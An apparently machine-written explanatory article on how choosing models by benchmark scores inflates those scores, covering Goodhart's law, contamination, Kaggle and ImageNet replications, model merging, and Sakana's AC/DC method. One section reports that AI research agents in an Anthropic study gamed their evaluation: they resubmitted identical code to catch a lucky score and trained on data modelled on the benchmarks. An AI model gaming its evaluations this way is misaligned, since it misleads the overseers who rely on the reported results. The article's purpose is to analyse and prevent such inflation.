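# Selecting language models on self-generated tasks to keep public benchmarks as a clean test

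## Why the test that chooses a model should not also grade it

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, usually train, adjust or combine many versions and keep the best. They most often compare the versions on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers that anyone can download and on which developers publish scores. The same scores are then used both to choose a model and to show the public how good it is. Choosing a model by its benchmark score makes that score an unreliable measure of the model's quality.

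One proposal is to choose a model using self-generated tasks and save public benchmarks for grading it. A language model writes a large set of tasks, the developer chooses among candidate models by their results on those tasks, and nobody consults the public benchmarks until the choice is final.

### Training, selection and final testing

The statistical rule behind the proposal predates language models. Sheldon's lecture slides *Methodology* (2014), which reproduce a page of the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, introduce the rule with two stories about the US Postal Service. In the first, the service loses a dollar every time its software confuses a handwritten 4 with a 9, and it wants to know how much to budget for next year. In the second, it wants to find the software setting that will make the fewest mistakes. The budget requires an accurate estimate of how many errors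 the software will make, but the service can choose the best setting as long as it ranks the settings correctly, even if its error estimate for every setting is wrong.

A developer with plenty of data therefore divides it into three parts: a training set to fit the models, a validation set to compare them and pick one, and a test set to estimate how often the chosen model will err on new data. The textbook gives half, a quarter and a quarter as a typical split, and recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. If the developer instead picks the model with the smallest test error, that error will understate the true one, "sometimes substantially".

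Sheldon warns that people use "validation" and "test" inconsistently, so this section uses plainer terms. A selection set is the set of tasks a developer uses to decide which models to keep. A held-out benchmark is a test the developer did not use to build or choose the models being graded.

Few developers reserve public benchmarks for a final test. One of the best known, MMLU, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and technology executives cite their companies' scores on it to shareholders. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* notes that practitioners put test sets on the internet even though statistics prescribed locking them away. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the field's resulting "iron rule", under which a new method is justified largely by beating the best earlier score on a relevant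 benchmark. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) adds that researchers commonly tune hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training, directly on the test set.

### Eighty equal models and one winner

A small calculation shows what goes wrong. Suppose 80 models have exactly the same ability, and each would answer 60% of all questions of a certain kind correctly. All of them take the same test of 500 such questions, drawn at random. The standard error of a single model's score is

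$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{500}} \approx 0.022,$$

or about 2.2 percentage points, so most of the scores fall between 56% and 64%. The developer, however, looks only at the highest. If the models' errors are independent, the largest of 80 such scores lies on average about 2.4 standard errors above the mean, which is a little over 5 points. The winner appears to be a 65% model. On a second random set of 500 questions it would score 60% on average, like all the others.

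The test was an unbiased measure of each of the 80 models, but picking the top score favored models that had scored too high by chance. This happened without any cheating or leaked test questions. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes the same effect across a whole leaderboard as "rank-induced bias", in which the scores of equally good models tend to be too high near the top and too low near the bottom.

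Real candidates do differ in ability, which changes the size of the error without removing it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula. On a fresh selection set, the measured gain of the best-looking of $K$ candidates overstates its true gain by

$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K,$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the measured scores, $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws (about 2.4 for 80), and $h^2$ is the share of the measured variance that comes from true differences. With 80 equal models $h^2$ is zero, and the winner's whole lead is luck. Now let the true accuracies also vary, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Half of the measured variance is then real, the top scorer stands about 7.5 points above the average, and roughly 3.8 of those points are luck. Picking that model was still sensible, since it probably is better than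 most. Quoting its score was the mistake. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, drew the practical lesson that low variance in a selection criterion matters at least as much as freedom from bias.

The example is too pessimistic because it assumes that the models' errors are independent. Models with similar designs and training data tend to miss the same questions. If a test contains many of those questions, all 80 scores drop together and no candidate gains a lead. If the 80 models were identical copies, choosing the "best" would add no upward bias. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large picture-recognition benchmark. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62%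 that independent mistakes would give.

Applying the 85% figure to the 80 language models only illustrates the rough size of the effect. Independent models with 60% accuracy would agree on 52% of questions. Agreement on 85% implies a correlation of about 0.69 between their errors, which reduces the winner's expected excess from a little over 5 points to about 3. Models descended from the same few parents may be even more alike. A developer who deliberately looks for models with different strengths gets less of this reduction.

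### Goodhart's law

The inflated winner is one instance of a wider problem. In 1975, writing about monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. The popular version, now known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops tracking what it was meant to measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens. Each involves a goal, here general ability, and a proxy for it, here a benchmark score.

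In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, selecting for a high score on an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's error. In the simplest case, proxy = goal + noise, and the scores of the 80 equal models differ only by noise. A longer test reduces the sampling noise but not the gap between what the questions cover and what the developer cares about. Manheim and Garrabrant consider some divergence from the goal unavoidable for any inexact measure.

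In extremal Goodhart, a score stops tracking the intended quality when selection pushes it beyond the range where people had observed the relationship. Among ordinary models, a score on short arithmetic problems may be a decent guide to general mathematical ability. But searching thousands of variants for the highest arithmetic score may select a model so specialised in short sums that it cannot follow a proof. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the regressional and extremal forms to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal form is harder to anticipate because the relationship changes suddenly.

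By Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, the causal form requires someone to intervene, so picking from a finished pool of models cannot produce it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of optimising against an automatic scorer, gives answer length as an example. Suppose longer answers tend to be better because informative answers take more words. If a developer notices this and tunes every candidate to write at length, the answers will get longer without improving, and a scorer that relies on length will still rate them higher.

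Finally, the adversarial form involves a second party with its own aims. If a hospital buys whichever model tops a leaderboard, vendors have a reason to reach the top by any means available. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. Singh and colleagues found that some providers had privately tested many variants there and published only the best performer, as Landgrebe and Smith (2026) recount in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) identifies the commercial stakes of the rankings as the incentive.

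*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to an earlier version of this classification, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional form does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is fair as history, but the distinction is still useful for choosing models because the remedies differ. A fresh test whose errors are independent of the first test's will expose a winner that was merely lucky. It will expose an over-specialised winner only if its questions go beyond the speciality, so two tests made up of short questions with exact answers can both miss the problem.

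*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The paper proves that which form occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. Long tails, meaning occasional very large gaps, make the strong form more likely.

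### Adaptive overfitting and contamination

Two problems that inflate test scores are often confused. Adaptive overfitting is score inflation caused by repeatedly choosing models or settings by their results on the same test. Contamination means that a model's training data includes test questions or close copies of them.

Adaptive overfitting builds up over repeated rounds of testing, whereas the choice among 80 was made once. A developer tests a model, sees the score, changes something and tests again, and each round carries a little information about those particular questions into the next model. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, illustrated the danger with a cartoon: if you test enough colours of jelly bean for a link with acne, one will eventually pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. This can happen without bad intentions, and *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the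 Test Set* names publication bias as one innocent cause.

Mania and colleagues put the largest likely error on the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$ for $k$ models chosen without reference to a test of $n$ questions. When each model may depend on earlier scores, the error can reach the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$. Going from 80 models to 8,000 on the same test multiplies the first figure by about 1.4 and the second by 10. The worst case can arise on a yes-or-no test if someone submits many sheets of random answers, keeps the sheets that scored above half, and lets them vote on each question. The vote combines the sheets' lucky guesses, so it scores well even though the person who submitted them knows nothing about the test. Replication studies of well-known image benchmarks have found far less inflation than this worst case allows.

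A model whose training data included a test's answers can score too high on its first attempt, so contamination does not require repeated testing or selection between models. Landgrebe and Smith describe a case involving SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software-repair problems. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark after an audit found, among other faults, that leading models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) makes the same distinction between leakage into training data and the reuse of a test under optimisation.

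The distinction matters because preventing one problem may not prevent the other. A developer who ignores a benchmark while choosing models cannot adapt to it, but the models' training data may still have contained the benchmark's questions.

### The AC/DC proposal and its premises

The fullest worked example of selection on self-generated tasks is AC/DC (Assessment Coevolving with Diverse Capabilities). Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) developed it at Sakana AI and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*. They merged existing models into new ones while another language model, the scientist model, wrote and revised tasks for them. A run produces a candidate pool of about 80 models and a synthetic task archive of around 1,000 tasks, each with its own scoring code. From the pool, the researchers chose the set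 of three or eight models with the highest coverage, which is the share of archive tasks that at least one model in the set solves. They then tested this set, which they call a task force, on public benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, science and programming.

Dai and colleagues state the benefit more strongly in some places than in others. When describing the method, they write that the choice of the task force is independent of the benchmarks, which avoids optimisation pressure and preserves generalisation to out-of-distribution domains (kinds of task that differ from those in a reference set, here the synthetic archive). In an appendix on their design choices, they add that the synthetic tasks encourage general capability instead of overfitting to particular metrics. Their strongest claim, later in the same appendix, is that choosing on synthetic coverage and then evaluating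 on held-out benchmarks amounts to "ensuring genuine out-of-distribution generalization".

In the textbook's terms, the archive is the selection set and the benchmarks are in the vault. The task force's coverage of the archive is likely to be too high, for the same reason that the best of 80 equal models appeared to score 65%. If the choice was independent of the benchmarks, that luck does not carry over to them, and their results are free of this bias. Independence makes the benchmark results more trustworthy, but it is not enough to "ensure" generalisation. A model can still do poorly on a clean test, and 80 equal models will still score 60% on fresh questions whichever one the developer picks.

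The full argument rests on three premises. One is that no benchmark information entered the process through the tasks, the starting models, the settings or the researchers' own decisions. If some did, the benchmarks were partly used for selection, and their scores may be inflated. Records of the work would largely settle whether this happened, and the researchers released their code, prompts and hand-picked starting tasks, so outsiders can check at least part of it.

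The argument also depends on the synthetic tasks being a fair proxy for general ability. If they reward something narrower, the selected task force will score no better on a clean benchmark than one chosen at random or by a cruder rule. An experimenter can check this by comparing sets of models with high and low synthetic coverage on tests that were not used to select them.

The remaining premise is that the benchmarks differ in kind from the synthetic tasks. If the archive were full of MMLU-style questions, a good MMLU score could still be a valid grade, but it would show success on familiar material. Human raters or measures of textual similarity can compare the two collections. This premise is in tension with the previous one, because tasks that resemble the benchmarks more closely usually predict benchmark results better. The archive has to resemble the benchmarks enough to guide the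 choice of model while still differing enough for success on them to count as out-of-distribution.

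## How far selection on public benchmarks inflates scores

Researchers can estimate how much selecting models on a benchmark inflates their scores by giving the same models new questions and measuring how far the scores fall. Scores may fall because developers picked models that happened to do well on the old questions, because the models had seen those questions in training, or because the new questions are harder. Selecting on self-generated tasks would remove only the first cause, so a large fall does not by itself show that the method is worth using.

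### Rebuilt image tests and Kaggle competitions

The best-known measurement concerns image classifiers. By 2019, researchers had been comparing models on the same ImageNet pictures for most of a decade, so adaptive overfitting had had plenty of time to build up. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny images, following the original procedures for collecting and labelling pictures. Existing classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new ImageNet test set than on the original, and 3 to 15 points less accurate on the new CIFAR-10 set.

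The order of the models hardly changed despite falls of that size, and the better models lost less than the worse ones. A one-point lead on the old test became a lead of about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 points for CIFAR-10. Adaptive overfitting should have produced the opposite pattern, because the newest and highest-scoring models came after the most rounds of tuning against the old test images. Their scores should therefore have contained the most luck and fallen furthest.

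The new pictures were harder. When Recht and colleagues kept only those that human annotators most readily matched to their labels, average accuracy rose to about 2 points above the original level. Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later traced most of the drop in ImageNet accuracy to a bias in how the replication had matched old and new pictures for difficulty, leaving about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained.

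The rankings survived because a harder test lowers every model's score by a similar amount, and because the classifiers tended to miss the same pictures, as Mania and colleagues found. A developer who had picked the higher-scoring of two models on the old test had usually picked the better one, even though both scored lower on new pictures. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) draws a similar lesson from ImageNet, that individual scores fluctuate and the robust signal is a ranking that stays stable across many evaluations. But the ImageNet models were often many points apart. The order of eighty closely related models separated by only one or two points can easily change on a new test.

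Contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, give cleaner evidence of how much selection inflates scores. During a contest, entrants repeatedly submit predictions and see their score on one part of the test data. The organisers use a second part only once, to decide the final ranking. Entrants don't have the answers to either part, and the two parts usually come from the same source, so a gap between the scores mostly reflects selection. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in more than a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The exceptions tended to be contests with small test sets, or contests where the two parts contained different kinds of data.

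### Fresh questions and private variants for language models

Language models learn from text across the internet, where benchmark questions also circulate, so contamination is a more serious possibility for them than it was for the image classifiers. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested for it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, using GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new word problems that human writers matched in style and difficulty to GSM8K, a popular public benchmark. The worst-affected models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems (13 in the paper's first version), while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

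The researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the old benchmark, GSM8K, as a rough sign of whether the model had been trained on it. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to lose more points, so contamination explains part of the fall. But the relationship was loose, and some of the remainder may come from developers choosing among training runs by their GSM8K scores. The study cannot separate this selection effect from the effect of training on material that merely resembles the benchmark.

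On Chatbot Arena it is easier to tell selection and training apart. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) counted 27 variants that Meta tested privately before releasing its Llama 4 models. To see how much luck such testing could exploit, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models. By chance alone, the copies finished 17 rating points apart, with other companies' models between them. A 17-point gap corresponds to winning only about 52% of votes against the lower-rated copy, but on a crowded leaderboard it made a difference of several places.

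In the same study, researchers fine-tuned a model on mixtures containing increasing amounts of Arena data. Its win rate on a test built from Arena-style prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its MMLU score did not improve. In these two experiments, training on data similar to the test's raised results far more than picking the higher-scoring copy.

In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) trained six small models, each with fewer than 250 million parameters, directly on the test questions of HELM-lite, a public suite of ten benchmarks. In one setup, they trained a model on nine of the benchmarks and tested it on all ten. A version of BART with 69 million parameters trained this way scored 88.5% on MMLU and 98.0% on GSM8K, while the highest leaderboard scores in May 2025 were 80.9% and 95.6%. On OpenBookQA, the benchmark left out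 of its training, it scored zero, compared with the leaderboard's highest score of 97.2%.

Random guessing on OpenBookQA's four-option questions would score about 25%, so a score of zero means the model did not produce answers in the right form. Hasan and colleagues deliberately built a worst case, which shows that contamination can raise a score all the way to perfect. Their experiment does not measure the effect of selection, because they did not choose among models by test score.

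OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified partly because of contamination too. Benchmarks also become less useful when models get too good at them. El Filali and Bedar describe MMLU as effectively solved by the leading models, which leaves little room for its scores to distinguish good models, whether or not the scores are inflated.

### Research agents that choose by their own validation scores

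AI research agents make selection easier to study because one system proposes, tests and discards many candidates in a single run. *MLE-bench* (2024) gives agents 75 past Kaggle contests to attempt offline. An agent writes and trains models, picks one to submit, and earns a medal if the submission would have placed high enough among the human entrants. In the original tests, OpenAI's o1-preview had a success rate of 16.9% with one attempt and 34.1% when the best of eight attempts counted, so an agent that could recognise the best of its eight attempts would roughly double its success rate.

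*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) examines how much agents lose because they cannot choose submissions by test score. The agents chose a final submission by its validation score, measured on data held out from the training set. The researchers compared this with an oracle that picks whichever candidate scored best on the real test. The oracle's medal rate was 9 to 13 percentage points higher, according to *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026). For comparison, the best combination of search method and tools in the 2025 paper raised the medal rate on a smaller version of the benchmark by about 8 points, from 39.6% to 47.7%.

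That gap is an upper limit on what better selection could recover. The oracle selects by test score, and the same score determines its medal, so its results are inflated by the same luck that makes the best of 80 equal models look good. Selecting by true quality, without seeing the test scores, would give a result somewhere between the agent's and the oracle's.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues then looked for the cause. Earlier researchers had found that agents' test results peaked and then declined during the search, and had attributed this to overfitting to the validation data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues first reproduced the old conditions, in which agents split the data as they liked and reported their own scores. They then set aside 10% of the labelled data to guide the search and another 10% to choose the final submission, kept both sets of labels hidden, and scored every candidate on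 the same examples with the same external code. Each condition covered 30 contests and ran for 72 hours. The results below are average percentile ranks, which show where an agent would place on the human leaderboard, from 0 to 100.

| Hours of search | Agents score themselves | Fixed, hidden scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43.4 | 59.9 |
| 24 | 56.8 | 71.8 |
| 72 | 56.3 | 76.0 |

The differences at 24 and 72 hours are 15.0 and 19.7 points, although the paper's text gives them as 13.0 and 18.4. Both pairs are large relative to the standard errors of about 4 points. The agents kept improving over the two extra days of search with fixed scoring, but not with self-reported scores.

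Test results differed only marginally between choosing the final candidate on the examples that guided the search and choosing it on the untouched 10%, and they kept rising under both rules. If the agents had been overfitting to the search examples, the first rule should have done clearly worse. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noise caused the earlier decline. Some candidates got an easy split of the data, and others had bugs in their scoring code, including one that produced perfect validation scores whatever the data.

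The difference between noise and overfitting is smaller than it sounds, because a search that keeps the highest of many noisy scores selects for luck whichever term is used. Giving each candidate its own split made this worse, because one candidate could get easier examples than another. When all candidates are scored on the same examples, much of that luck is shared and cancels out in the comparison. The experiment is evidence against the idea that, at this amount of computing, agents had tailored their solutions to particular examples in a fixed set. The researchers expect that this could still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

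*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines why the gap usually stays small when an agent consults the same validation set many times. Its title suggests that compression is the reason. At most $2^b$ solutions can be described in $b$ bits, so a solution with such a short description belongs to a list that could have been written before anyone saw the validation data, however many rounds of feedback led to it. The milder of the two limits for repeated testing, on the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, then applies, with $\log k$ proportional to $b$. A standard model with a few well-chosen settings has a short description, unlike a table of answers to the validation questions.

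### Optimising against a single benchmark

Most of the studies so far compare scores on a test with scores on fresh questions of roughly the same kind. Selection can do more damage when the developer cares about something broader than the test. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic in which agents running on the company's Claude model devised training methods to correct faults such as deception or flattery in smaller models. The agents proposed a method, trained a small model with it, saw its benchmark scores and tried again.

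*Good Ideas Are Already Abundant* (2026), a commentary, describes an experiment in which the agents could see only one benchmark, which measured resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in a text to hijack a model). The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untreated model's score and a perfect score on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, which the agents had not used, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. The researchers attributed this to the method adapting to surface features of the first benchmark, rather than memorising its questions.

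This is the strongest case here in which selecting by score produced a gain that did not carry over to similar tests. The gain in the example of the 80 equal models was only luck, but here the method did work on questions of that format, so a new batch of them might well have confirmed the 70.9%.

In the main experiments, which used three to five benchmarks for each fault, the top-ranked method beat the untreated model on a held-out benchmark for all ten faults. Anthropic adds that the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, *Good Ideas Are Already Abundant* points out that the researchers had used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods before testing the larger models. It was therefore part of the selection set for those later tests. Petri, an automated audit that puts models through simulated conversations, was the only test not used to choose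 the methods.

Some agents also tried to exploit random variation in the scores. The monitoring system confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 research attempts, and the most common method was to resubmit identical code in the hope of a better score. One such entry reached the top three. Other agents contaminated their training data by modelling it on the benchmarks. Giving each piece of code a fixed score stops the first kind of cheating, but stopping the second requires inspecting the training data.

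Success on a held-out dataset may still not carry over to ordinary use. In an earlier Anthropic study, nine Claude agents developed methods for training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic measured their progress on chat tasks, then tried the two best methods on other datasets. The agents far outperformed human researchers, but The Decoder reports that the effect disappeared when Anthropic applied the winning method to its production models. The change from small research models to production systems could explain this even if the method did not overfit to the chat tasks.

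### Merging models by their benchmark scores

Model merging combines the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same base model. It requires no further training, so a developer can make thousands of merges with little compute and keep the ones that score best. AC/DC builds on this practice, but it guides the search with an archive of synthetic tasks instead of the benchmark tasks that earlier merging methods used.

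Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, automated the search for merging recipes at Sakana AI. An evolutionary algorithm generated recipes, scored the resulting models and used the best to generate new recipes. One experiment combined a Japanese language model with two English-language mathematics models. The search used 1,069 GSM8K problems translated into Japanese, and the final test used 250 others. The merged model solved 52.0% of the test problems, compared with 30.0% for its best parent. Because the search had not used those 250 problems, lucky picks during the search could not inflate the test score. But both sets came from the same benchmark, so the result shows skill at GSM8K-style problems, not how far that skill extends.

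CycleQD, a later Sakana method, searches for several skills at once. In *Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD*, Kuroki, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) started from three experts they had fine-tuned for coding, database queries and operating-system commands. In each of 1,200 generations, the method merged two parent models, altered the result slightly and scored it on all three tasks. It compared models on one task at a time and grouped them by their scores on the other two, so each model competed only with models that had similar scores on those two. At the end, the researchers merged the best model for each task into one.

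They split each task's data in half, using one half for the search and the other for testing. The percentages below show how much each stage contributed.

| Model | Coding (MBPP+) | Databases | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67.3 | 5.3 | 25.2 |
| Expert fine-tuned for that task | 70.4 | 42.4 | 30.4 |
| Plain average of the three experts | 72.9 | 24.7 | 42.6 |
| CycleQD | 76.4 | 38.2 | 42.6 |

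Most of the database skill came from training the expert, and CycleQD lost a little of it. On operating-system commands, averaging the experts without search did as well as 1,200 generations of search. The search improved on plain averaging by 3.5 points in coding and 13.5 in databases. The operating-system scores are also biased upward, independently of the search, because the researchers saved computing time by first removing problems that neither the experts nor the GPT models they tried could solve.

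Kuroki and colleagues also tested the final model on benchmarks outside the search. It beat the base model by about 14% on MBPP+, the coding benchmark used in the search, but by only 10% on HumanEval+ and 3% on BigCodeBench, two other programming tests. On GSM8K, it scored 88% of what the base model did. The search probably did not cause that loss, because the three experts were already at 82% to 93% of the base model's score before merging. The smaller gains on the other coding tests might reflect some specialisation in MBPP+, but scores are easier to raise on some benchmarks than on others, which could also explain the difference.

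A direct test of whether merging overfits to its search tasks would compare the same models' scores on the search questions and on new questions of the same kind. Kuroki and colleagues attribute one result to overfitting. When they altered the merged models with unstructured random noise, the average test score was 48.5%, compared with 49.4% without alteration. Restricting the changes to the main directions in which the experts differed from the base model raised it to 51.7%. Overfitting would produce this pattern, but so would noise that damaged the models. Scores on the search half would distinguish these explanations, but the published comparison gives only one score per task.

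Dai and colleagues came closer to measuring the inflation when they compared AC/DC with two benchmark-trained methods, CycleQD and the related Dominated Novelty Search (DNS). Those two methods searched on 50 questions from each of four benchmarks. On those 200 questions, the top five models had a combined coverage of 56.5% for CycleQD and 60.5% for DNS, and the top twenty reached 65% and 70%. These figures cannot be compared with the test results to measure the inflation, because the test results are for sets of three and eight models and include only two of the four benchmarks used in the search. Neither paper therefore measures how much benchmark-driven merging overfits.

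There is reason to expect that selection noticeably inflates the search scores. With 50 questions, the standard error for a model with 60% accuracy is about 7 points, three times that of the 500-question test in the earlier example. Merges from the same parents make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation of the winner's score by an unknown amount. A future study could measure the inflation with very little extra work by recording each surviving model's score in every generation on both the search questions and an equal number of unused ones.

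Even modest inflation would matter in this setting. An unexplained fall of 3.6 points was small compared with a decade of progress on ImageNet, but AC/DC's average lead in coverage over a single general model with the same number of attempts is only 2 to 2.5 points. A lead that small could come entirely from choosing the winners on the same benchmarks used to grade them.

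## Generating the tasks and the candidate models

AC/DC guards against this by generating its own selection tasks during the search, so the tasks and the models change together. A run starts from at least three seed models that share a base model. Dai and colleagues usually used a general assistant, a mathematics model and a programming model. The scientist model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, writes a first batch of tasks from a few hand-picked seed tasks, and the search then runs for 50 generations.

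In each generation, the program merges pairs of the 16 active models to make 8 new ones, tests these on 250 active tasks and keeps 16 of the 24 models. Every fifth generation, it saves a copy of the active models, and the scientist model writes new tasks. By the end of a run, the filters have accepted about 1,000 tasks and rejected about as many. Ten saves of 16 models would make 160, but the candidate pool holds only about 80, so many models probably stayed active from one save to the next.

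A run takes about 324 GPU hours, including hosting the scientist model, which the instructions for Sakana AI's *AC/DC* code put on four GPUs. That is about 4 GPU hours per saved model, or 0.8 for each of the 400 merges. Dai and colleagues compare this with the 100 to 100,000 GPU hours that reinforcement learning can take for a single model with 7 billion parameters. The comparison favors merging because it leaves out the large amount of compute already used to train the seed models.

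### Writing a task

AC/DC generates tasks by extending a method from *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) for finding out what a model can and cannot do. Each task is a short Python program with three parts: one holds the data for two versions of the task, one turns the data into instructions, and one scores an answer as 0 or 1.

The scoring code depends on the kind of task. For a calculation, it computes the right answer and compares the submitted answer with it. For a programming task, it runs the submitted function on test cases. For an essay or a proof, it sends the answer and a list of criteria to the scientist model, which acts as the judge. Half of the ten example tasks that Dai and colleagues published rely on this judge.

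Scoring by code can be strict about format. In one published task, the model must calculate, to two decimal places, the area of a segment of a circle with a radius of 5 and an angle of 60 degrees. The answer "2.26" scores 1, but "2.26 square units" scores 0 because the code cannot convert it to a number. Each response must also fit into 512 tokens (pieces of words), so the search favours models that answer briefly and follow instructions exactly.

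A programming task from the same collection shows how a task gets into the archive. It asks for a function that finds the longest common subsequence of two lists, the longest series of items that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. For ABCDE and ABDFG, the answer is ABD. Each version of the task has three pairs of lists, and the function must return the correct answer for all three. Dai and colleagues published the finished task without its parent or earlier drafts, so its exact history is unknown, but every task goes through the same steps.

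To request a new task, the program gives the scientist model a parent task from the active set, along with three others for reference. The request depends on the parent's pass rate, which is the share of current models that solve it, with a difficulty threshold of 0.5. If the parent is too easy, the scientist model writes a harder related task, and if it is too hard, an easier one. If the parent's difficulty is suitable, the model writes a new task that may be related to the parent or come from a different field. For example, the subsequence task could have started as a simpler list exercise that most models solved.

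Adjusting the difficulty keeps the archive useful for choosing models, because tasks that every model solves, or that none solves, cannot tell the models apart. In one run, Dai and colleagues let the scientist model add only two kinds of task, harder ones and novel ones, and tracked which kind it added. Most additions were harder tasks for most of the run, but at generation 45 only 23 of 71 were. The researchers took this as a sign that the tasks had reached the limits of the models' abilities. But faulty tasks also have low pass rates, so a growing number of them could cause the same shift.

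### Checking a task

Each new task has to differ from those already in the archive. An embedding model converts the task's description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and the program finds the three archive tasks with the most similar vectors. For the subsequence task, these were probably other exercises on lists and strings. The scientist model then judges whether the new task is "interestingly new" compared with the three archive tasks. This step can catch differences that the vectors don't reflect, since tasks with similar wording may require different skills.

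Dai and colleagues tested this filter and several other parts of AC/DC by leaving them out and measuring the coverage of the resulting task forces on seven public benchmarks. The full method, applied to Qwen2 models, reached 60.8% coverage with three models and 69.0% with eight. Without the novelty filter, coverage fell by 0.5 points with three models and 0.4 points with eight.

The researchers also tracked the archive's Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct items in a collection. It rose throughout the run that allowed only harder and novel tasks, but by less at each update. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the score, which is based on embeddings, may miss differences in meaning. It can also rise because the scientist model describes familiar skills in new words.

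Once a task has passed the novelty check, the scientist model tries to solve it, and the program runs the scoring code on the attempt. If the code crashes, the scientist model receives the error message and repairs the code. If the result points to a mistake in the task's logic, the model revises the task. It can make these repairs and revisions for up to three rounds in all. The researchers also instruct it to look for ambiguous instructions, questions that give away their answers, and ways to score without doing the task.

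The last check removes any task that no model in the population solves and puts its parent back. This removes some tasks with wrong answer keys, because no model's answer matches the key. It also removes valid tasks that are too hard for the current models, so the tasks in the archive cannot become much harder than what the population can solve.

The subsequence task ended up in the archive with a wrong answer key. Its second version gives ABCDE as the longest common subsequence of ABCDE and EDCBA. No two letters appear in the same order in both, so the right answer is a single letter and a correct function fails. The first version can also penalise a correct function, because for ABCBDAB and BDCABA it accepts only BCBA, although BDAB and BCAB are just as long.

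The novelty check does not test answer keys, but a correct attempt by the scientist model should have been marked wrong on the second version, exposing the mistake. The researchers' instructions may explain why the mistake was not repaired. They allow a failed attempt if the task is valid and the failure comes from its difficulty, so a scientist model that treats its own key as correct can misclassify a task with a wrong key as a hard one. If the program treated the two versions as one task, the last check may have missed the problem because some models could solve the first version.

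An answer key that no model can match does little harm to the selection, since every model scores zero. Scoring code that rewards the wrong behaviour is more serious. Another published task asks for the simplest form of expressions such as (x + 3)(x − 3). Its code simplifies the submitted answer before comparing it with the right one, so a model can get full marks by copying the expression unchanged.

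The judge can fail in a similar way. One task requires a position paper on genetic engineering that cites at least three peer-reviewed sources. Neither the model nor the judge can look up sources, so invented references may pass. In the researchers' human study, reviewers rated 97.8% of a sample of tasks as correct, but they had instructions to focus on the task's definition rather than on how the code implemented it. The study also did not compare the judge's decisions with human decisions.

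### Changing the scientist model

The scientist model writes the tasks, decides which are new and judges many of the answers, so its tendencies could affect the whole selection set. Dai and colleagues repeated a run with a larger and newer scientist model, Qwen3-235B-A22B. They kept the prompts and settings they had tuned for the original model, and the new one often reached the length limit before it finished writing a task.

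| Scientist model | Tasks in archive | Coverage, three models | Coverage, eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | over 1,000 | 58.2% | 66.9% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 555 | 57.6% | 65.5% |

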